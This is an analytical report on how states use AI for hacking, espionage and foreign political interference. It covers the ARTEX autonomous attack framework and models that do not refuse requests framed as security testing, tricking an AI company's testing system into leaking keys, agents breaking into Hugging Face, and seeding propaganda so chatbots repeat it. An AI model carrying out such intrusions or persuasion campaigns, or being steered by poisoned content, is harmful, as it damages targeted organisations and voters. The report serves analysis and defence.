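Several Chinese cases involve ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026. He said it was meant for authorised security testing. ARTEX runs teams of AI agents on a model that the user connects, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers most often use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which don't seem to refuse requests that users describe as security testing. *FBI flash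 alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and withdrew it in October. Other people continue to share copies.

Two groups aligned with China have reportedly used ARTEX for large campaigns. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says that Storm-0940 broke into a backup service and then tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 of them compromised, or about 7 percent. The other group, Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. Such low success rates matter less to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort.

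In December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using the AI-powered tool ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The extent of the breaches was unclear. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. President Trump played down the affair, saying "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* says that tools like ARTEX try known flaws that organisations have not yet fixed, so the hackers may not have needed an especially advanced model.

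Public accounts of these ARTEX campaigns do not say which models the state-linked groups used. In another campaign, which the security firm Hunt.io found in June, hackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, against government targets in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The article describes the hackers as Chinese but does not say whom they worked for, so any state involvement is unclear.

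Attribution, or establishing who was behind an operation, is getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, but Anthropic says they no longer can, because AI gives criminals and lone activists similar abilities. The members of the Chinese-speaking group that searched for zero-days, for example, could have been contractors, criminals or students building a reputation. Two were undergraduates in Hunan province, and the group collected material that would interest Chinese intelligence, but most of the break-ins that its members carried out themselves were at Chinese organisations. A government that guesses wrongly in such a case could punish a rival for an operation the rival did not order.

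The Slovak security company ESET found that between April and September 2026, state-linked hacking groups used AI mainly to speed up laborious jobs, such as writing malicious software and building decoy websites (BNT News, *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти*, 2026).

### What a state with a frontier model might gain

Britain's AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own with an 80 percent success rate. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted, according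 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much a lead matters. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, a model that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. A six-month lead therefore means tasks about 2.4 times as long if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about 1.7 times as long if it is eight months. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and it can no longer measure the newest models' limits well because they complete almost all of its longest tasks.

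A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5 and one for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A spy who can keep trying may not need the better model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

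1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nine independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, give a 61 percent chance that at least one succeeds, about the same as a single attempt at 60 percent. A frontier model is therefore most useful against a defender who would notice the first failure and block the next attempt. Many organisations would not notice, which helps explain why state groups can get results with cheap models.

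The tests probably overstate what a model could do against a well-protected agency, since the simulated networks are undefended. But AISI also limits how much computing power a model can use on each task and gives it only simple tools, which makes the tests understate its abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some of these skills carry over to real systems.

A secret advance could also help a state decode encrypted messages that its spies had stored in the hope of reading them later. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, according to The Straits Times, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Software companies can patch a flaw, but the patch doesn't protect messages that a rival has already stored. If one state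 learned to break a common form of encryption and kept quiet, other governments might go on using it for years.

American laboratories lead in AI, so the United States is best placed to have a secret advantage today. To gain one, an authoritarian state would have to overtake those laboratories, find a different kind of breakthrough, or steal their advances.

### How an advance could reach an intelligence service

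China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with other laws. Some legal scholars think this duty is narrower than Western officials suggest, but a Chinese AI company would have no independent court in which to argue that. If the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, asked for early access to a model, the company would have little chance of refusing.

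A Chinese rule in force since September 2021 gives the state another way to benefit from a powerful AI model, even if it never obtains the model. A company that makes network products must report a flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Nobody may pass details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand* that some reports reach a body run by the Ministry of State Security. If Chinese companies used a powerful model to check their own products, the state could learn about many flaws before users abroad had a fix.

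The Chinese government has shown that it expects early reports of software flaws. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

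Chinese intelligence services also buy from private hacking companies. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of one such company, i-Soon, with breaking into email accounts and selling Chinese security agencies access for $10,000 to $75,000 an inbox. A contractor like i-Soon could adopt a new AI model without a formal government order to the laboratory that built it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says China has spent a decade building up its supply of trained hackers, who can now use capable domestic models.

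There is no public proof that a Chinese laboratory has given an intelligence service a model it withheld from everyone else. Most of China's leading developers publish their weights, so a service that gets a model early usually has it to itself only until release. This would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, whether to make more money or because the government told them to. Russia, Iran and North Korea may have as much power over their companies, but none of them has a frontier developer to compel.

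Democratic governments can also make companies help them spy. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court, which meets in secret, approves the procedures but not each target. US agencies also keep some software flaws secret. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

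Independent checks can still limit government surveillance. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused and fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful, and Congress ended the programme. A Chinese company or newspaper that opposed its country's intelligence services like this would face far greater danger and have little chance of winning.

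But these checks mainly protect Americans. Section 702 exists to collect intelligence on foreigners, and an American company may help its government voluntarily, to win contracts or because it agrees with the aim. A Chinese ministry should expect American spies to use the best models they can get. Courts and a free press make the public more likely to learn about abuses and somebody more likely to stop them, but they don't prevent a democracy from using AI to spy on its rivals.

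### AI developers as targets

A state that cannot build a frontier model could try to steal one. With the weights, it could run the model on its own chips, free of the developer's safeguards. It would still need enough computing power, and the weights would lose value as better models appeared. Stolen research methods could stay useful for longer, because they would help the state's own laboratories build the next model.

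In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, but OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

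In 2023, somebody also leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. But investigators do not seem to have publicly proven that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. In early 2026, Security Affairs reported Google's finding that state-backed hacking groups had not breached frontier models. Foreign companies have found it easier to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. A careful thief might also leave no trace, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

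Anthropic says that a Russian-speaking criminal group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its access keys, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude. All of them failed, but a state would have more money and patience, and could also recruit or threaten employees.

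The size of a model's weights helps defenders somewhat. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to copy them. If the developer limited outgoing data from that system to one megabit a second, copying them would take about three months, long enough for somebody to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk. Hackers can also steal this much data, as the criminal group ShinyHunters did recently when it took more than a terabyte from one technology provider.

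Outside assessments suggest that the leading companies are not yet secure against the most capable states. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that Anthropic keeps some of its protections secret. RAND may therefore have missed some defences. Still, young companies that have grown this quickly probably cannot yet keep out the best intelligence services, since the CIA and FBI apparently cannot either.

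Better security can conflict with outside oversight. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Each evaluator with access is another person or computer that a spy could target, and Llama has already leaked through approved researchers. Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work on the company's machines, where they can test a model but not copy it.

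Spies also target the people who shape AI policy. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) describes a China-linked group's efforts to steal American experts' passwords and learn about US strategy and regulation. The targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of these institutions also host informal meetings where American and Chinese experts discuss AI safety. If participants think the other side is reading their email, they will probably say less at those meetings.

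### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Attackers have gained most from speed. The FBI says that in some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system still takes an hour. He also thinks organisations can no longer count on being too obscure to attack, since AI agents have time to search even their forgotten websites and old software.

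Defenders have some advantages too. Today's attack tools are noisy, so they are likely to set off alarms and enter decoy systems. They also depend heavily on known weaknesses, so installing updates promptly and improving login protection still stop many attacks. Software makers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

Much depends on whether defenders or attackers get a new ability first. If defenders get a model H months before attackers do, and an organisation needs T months to find and fix the flaws the model can reveal, the organisation is exposed for T − H months, or not at all if H is larger than T.

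Defenders might get a closed model five months before attackers get an open one of similar ability, which is within AISI's estimate of the lag. A company that needs three months to fix its systems would then be safe, but a hospital that needs a year would be exposed for seven months. If a hostile state instead got the model five months before anyone else, even the company would be exposed for eight months. A hostile state's secret advance would therefore be more dangerous than the same ability in a published model, although a published model reaches many more attackers.

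The formula leaves out spies who use a closed model under a false identity, as GTG-1002 did, and so benefit before an open model catches up. It also assumes that defenders use their head start, which many will not do because they lack staff or run old equipment that nobody updates. CISA, which helps American organisations defend themselves, has lost many staff to job cuts and has gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed director.

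For now, AI probably favours attackers against poorly defended organisations, which include many local governments, hospitals and small suppliers. Well-funded software companies may gain an advantage over attackers, because they can use a model to search all their code before release and leave fewer flaws for anyone else to find. Governments can help defenders without a rival's agreement, by giving them early access to strong models and paying for repairs at organisations that cannot afford them.

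## How AI could be used for political interference abroad

Influence operations are coordinated efforts, usually covert, to sway opinion or politics in another country. Some involve stealing documents and publishing them, as when Russian military hackers stole Democratic Party emails and leaked them during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Most need no hacking. They mainly need messages whose real source stays hidden, and AI makes those messages cheaper to produce. A government might also influence people through the answers that AI models give them.

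Authoritarian states run many of the known operations, but democracies run them too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines.

### How an operation works, stage by stage

Operators first choose an audience, which used to take analysts who knew the country well. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company had used Claude to combine census data with millions of Malaysian voter records. The company's platform targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and focused on disputes over race, religion and royalty. AI makes this kind of sorting much less work. It is less clear that AI finds the right message, since it is hard to tell from a voter's age and district what would change their mind.

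AI has probably cut the costs of political interference most in producing material. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Operators also ask models to hide signs of machine writing, with mixed results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a pro-Russian article on a Ghanaian news site that was garbled because somebody had removed its em dashes.

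Next, operators need accounts that look real. A new account that posts only about politics attracts suspicion, so the Malaysian platform had software to make its accounts, including about a thousand on X, look ordinary before it used them. AI can also hold conversations. An operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. But platforms still catch many false accounts. By its own count, a Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days.

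Reaching real people is the hardest stage of an influence operation, and AI helps least with it. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, used ChatGPT to generate seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Both were generated by the same model, so the size of the existing audience probably explains most of the difference.

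Operators who lack an audience can use someone else's, sometimes by paying for it. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos that attacked a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Researchers attributed them to a Russian group they call Storm-1516, which often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. A new account with few followers posted the videos on X, and 15 suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day. Russian operators increasingly pay influencers to spread such content, and AI does little to lower the price of a popular influencer.

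Finally, operators try to measure their effect. AI can build a dashboard of likes and views, but many of these may come from other fake accounts. One request on the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. To measure persuasion, an operator would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. Contractors have little reason to do this, because the results might disappoint their clients.

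### Documented operations and their reach

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, the material stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories mean the material spread further, and Category Four includes material that mainstream media carried. The scale does not measure whether anyone believed the material.

The table includes two other cases from OpenAI reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers posts from China about data centres and tariffs. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in ways that flattered Russia.

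| Operation | Scale | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | Category One, with little or no engagement for most posts |
| LKM Company's fake news sites | About 70 sites and more than 300 X accounts | Category Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 false influencer accounts | Category Three |
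| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | A website, social media accounts and about a dozen Telegram channels | Low Category Three, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most channels |
| Pro-Russian articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", apparently an invented scholar | 53 articles | Low Category Four, because African news sites published some of them |
| Russian-directed content on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Category Four |

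The operations that spread furthest used radio stations and news sites that people already followed. Anthropic found the same pattern in its nine cases, most of which drew little or no genuine engagement.

OpenAI's largest Chinese case supports the same conclusion. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province. One unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) getting more than 300 shares or comments.

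But many of these operations aimed to silence critics of the Chinese government, and harassment can seriously harm a dissident even if hardly anyone else reads the posts. Operators spread a fake obituary of one dissident and filed thousands of complaints against another to get his account restricted. According to the reports, some targets had posted less or given up, though OpenAI could not confirm most of this.

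These cases are a biased sample, because each company sees only operations that used its own models. Anthropic stopped several before they had built an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect early discovery. OpenAI also has an interest in how the public sees data centres. Its evidence shows that Chinese operators tried to exploit American worries about electricity prices, but those worries are real and the operators had no visible effect on them.

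Counts of posts or views are poor evidence that an influence campaign changed votes. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from American Twitter users to the posts they could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those heavily exposed were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and left out the leaked emails, so it does not settle whether Russia affected the result.

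### The GoLaxy documents

The most ambitious known plans to use AI in Chinese influence operations appear in 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the documents in August 2025. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company.

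GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, reportedly collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false identities, according to Lawfare. Earlier political targeting relied on broad groups such as single mothers in Michigan, but GoLaxy wanted to design an identity for a single target, according to The Record.

AI Incident Database (2025) lists three alleged campaigns by GoLaxy. In 2020, the company allegedly monitored 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts as part of an effort against critics of the city's new National Security Law. In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's zero-Covid policy. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. GoLaxy had also profiled 117 members of the US Congress and 2,000 American thought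 leaders, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*. The company denies planning influence operations against American leaders.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, but weaker evidence of what it did. In *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, Schneier (2025) highlights the financial targets and competitive bids behind such work, which give a company reason to exaggerate. Vanderbilt University (2025) wrote only that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A profile of an American politician also doesn't prove there was a campaign against that politician, since lobbyists and embassies keep profiles too.

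There is no public evidence that GoLaxy changed an election. The Democratic Progressive Party kept Taiwan's presidency in 2024 but lost its majority in the legislature, and neither result shows what would have happened without the company's advice.

GoLaxy is part of a wider market. OpenAI thinks the operators of the data-centre campaign worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Using contractors lets officials deny responsibility. It also makes attribution harder, because the same company may do ordinary commercial work too.

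### What persuasion experiments show

Most known operations publish posts and articles. AI may be more persuasive in conversation, where it can answer a person's particular objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Human persuaders did less well:

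| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but still finished 4.1 points behind it.

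The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader had made things up.

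The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

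In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates rather than policies. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. Americans had probably already heard more about their candidates, so a chatbot would have had less to add.

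### Why the results may not carry over to an election

The people in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. A foreign government would have to get voters to start such a conversation and stay in it, while rival campaigns, friends and news reports pulled them in other directions. Even if the conversation changed how voters rated a policy or candidate on a scale, it would not necessarily change how they voted.

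A simple calculation shows how much depends on reach. If a share r of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, and it wins over a share e of them who would otherwise have backed someone else, the candidate's share of the vote rises by

r × e.

If 2 percent of voters had the conversation and it won over 4 percent of them, the favored candidate would gain 0.08 percentage points. If all those voters came from the main rival, the margin between the candidates would change by 0.16 points, which could decide only an extremely close race. Reaching ten times as many voters would increase the gain tenfold, and no model is likely to improve it that much by arguing better.

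Because a chatbot's effect on voters fades, an operator could start conversations just before polling day or repeat them, though nobody yet knows whether repetition maintains the effect. Opponents can also use AI, and the effects of two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel out, unless a foreign government's chatbot reached people whom the domestic campaigns had ignored.

### Whether propaganda sites can shape chatbots' answers

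A government that can influence a chatbot people already use doesn't need to find its own audience. Russia's Pravda network (unrelated to the newspaper) may be trying to do this. Its websites mostly republish pro-Kremlin material. The Daily Declaration (2025) reported that the network covered at least 150 domains, 46 languages and 49 countries, and published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, calls the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with material so that large language models will repeat it.

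The material can enter a model's training data, or a chatbot can find it later while searching the web. Web search is the easier route to exploit because a new page may appear in answers soon after publication, but it is also easier for a developer to fix by blocking the site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia and in user-written fact checks on X, which could make both people and software more likely to treat the material as reliable.

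Two tests in 2025 gave very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. A later audit, run from Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2025).

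The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true. Reliable outlets may not have covered an obscure claim, so a search finds mainly propaganda. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, as Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few poor performers raised the average. The later audit, though small, is the better guide to ordinary questions about Russia, while NewsGuard's test shows what can happen when somebody asks about a rumour that reliable outlets have ignored.

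Neither test shows what the network's owners intend. The owners might want search traffic or human readers. The tests also examined only answers, and an answer that repeats a false claim may not convince the person who asked.

### Political bias in exported models

A state can influence a model more directly by regulating the company that makes it. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine state power.

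In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the government of China's main rival, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's independent study.

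Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. But a fluent answer that leaves out the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 may seem complete to someone who has never heard of them.

American models have political biases too. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions. The study measured perceptions, so it can't establish which answers were unfair. An American company can also change its model's politics abruptly. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

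The US government also has some influence over the political content of language models. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Companies that want federal contracts have a reason to comply, but they can still sell models that criticise the president. Chinese companies are not free to offer the Chinese public a model that criticises Xi Jinping.

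These studies are a poor basis for ranking the two countries' models, because one measured refusals about China and another measured how Americans perceived answers about American politics. A fair comparison would require asking every model about the failings of both governments, in several languages. There is little evidence on how either kind of bias affects users abroad over months or years.

### Depending on another country's models

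Countries that cannot train a frontier model have to build on someone else's. Singapore's national AI programme had built its Southeast Asian language models on American ones, but in 2025 it also adopted Alibaba's Qwen. A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it after a dispute with the supplier, and can retrain it. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove its censorship of Chinese political topics.

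Retraining works best on problems that somebody has already noticed. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accident of training. A government testing the model for political bias would be unlikely to also check the code it writes.

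Closed models create a different dependence, because the supplier can change the model without notice or withdraw it. Anthropic reportedly did the latter in June 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest rely on the same company's model, the company can favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A government with enough control over the company could make that decision for it.

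Small countries can reduce these risks without training a frontier model. They can test foreign models in their own languages before schools and ministries adopt them, and keep a second supplier's model ready. These steps would make a sudden change easier to notice and escape, though they would not remove foreign influence.

### Whether the fears are overstated

Those who doubt that AI will transform foreign political interference have mostly been right so far. Before the 2024 US election, an intelligence official called AI a "malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to VOA's *AI not yet a 'revolutionary influence tool,' US says* (2024). Some of the most prominent Russian fakes did not need AI. In 2026, the New York Times reported American assessments that Russia's activity before the midterms seemed smaller and less coordinated than in earlier campaigns.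 Propagandists had plenty of material before AI, but they have always been short of attention and trust, which a language model does not automatically provide.

The counterargument is that past elections are weak evidence of what more capable systems could do. In 2024, American officials attributed the weak results of foreign operations partly to poor-quality fakes, restrictions on advanced AI tools, and the trouble Russia, Iran and China had developing their own models. Operators can now avoid those restrictions by using Chinese open-weight models. Known operations have also rarely used the conversational persuasion that worked so well in experiments, so their poor results don't show how effective it would be.

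Investigators may also detect fewer foreign influence operations than they used to. The Trump administration has closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that such work threatened free speech (Lianhe Zaobao's *【美国中期选举】美情报人士：中俄伊利用生成式AI介入选举*). With fewer people looking, a lack of known operations is weaker evidence that none are taking place.

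There is little evidence that AI interference has already decided national elections. The prediction that it will remain ineffective is also weak, because it depends on foreign governments still struggling to reach people. That could change if they gained influence over the assistants and companion chatbots that many people already talk to every day.

Overstating the danger also does harm, since many Russian operations aim to make voters distrust elections. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream domestic party had paid for part of that campaign, apparently without meaning to help him. The annulment cancelled more than nine million votes, and nobody has shown how many of them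 the campaign changed.

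## What governments have agreed so far

Since 2023, governments have reached several agreements about AI, including some between states that spy on one another's AI companies. In various groupings, they have promised to study the risks of frontier models, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The Council of Europe's treaty is the only legally binding agreement in this table, and it binds only the states that ratify it. None of the agreements gives anyone the right to inspect a laboratory or a model.

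| Agreement | Who joined | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study frontier risks together | Nobody |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Work out when a model's risks become severe | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Publish safety policies and hold back models that are too dangerous | The companies themselves |
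| Council of Europe treaty, September 2024 | The US, UK, EU and others signed | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to one another |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | US and China | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, but not the US or UK | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Nobody |
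| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily | Nobody |
| Washington agreement, September 2026 | US and China | Hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel | Nobody |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China, by the American account | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody |

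### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit, the American and Chinese governments both accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's most lasting product is the series of scientific reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes for testing models at the summit, and these became AISI and CAISI.

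The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers, including China's Z.ai, agreed to define the level at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model exceeds it. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese.

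France shifted the focus of the Paris summit towards investment and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

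The United States signed again a year later in India, where the declaration committed countries to little. The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the language about severe risks has become weaker. These changes are probably linked, since a government that rejects outside limits on its companies can sign a text about spreading AI's benefits without accepting such limits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

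### The testing network and the United Nations

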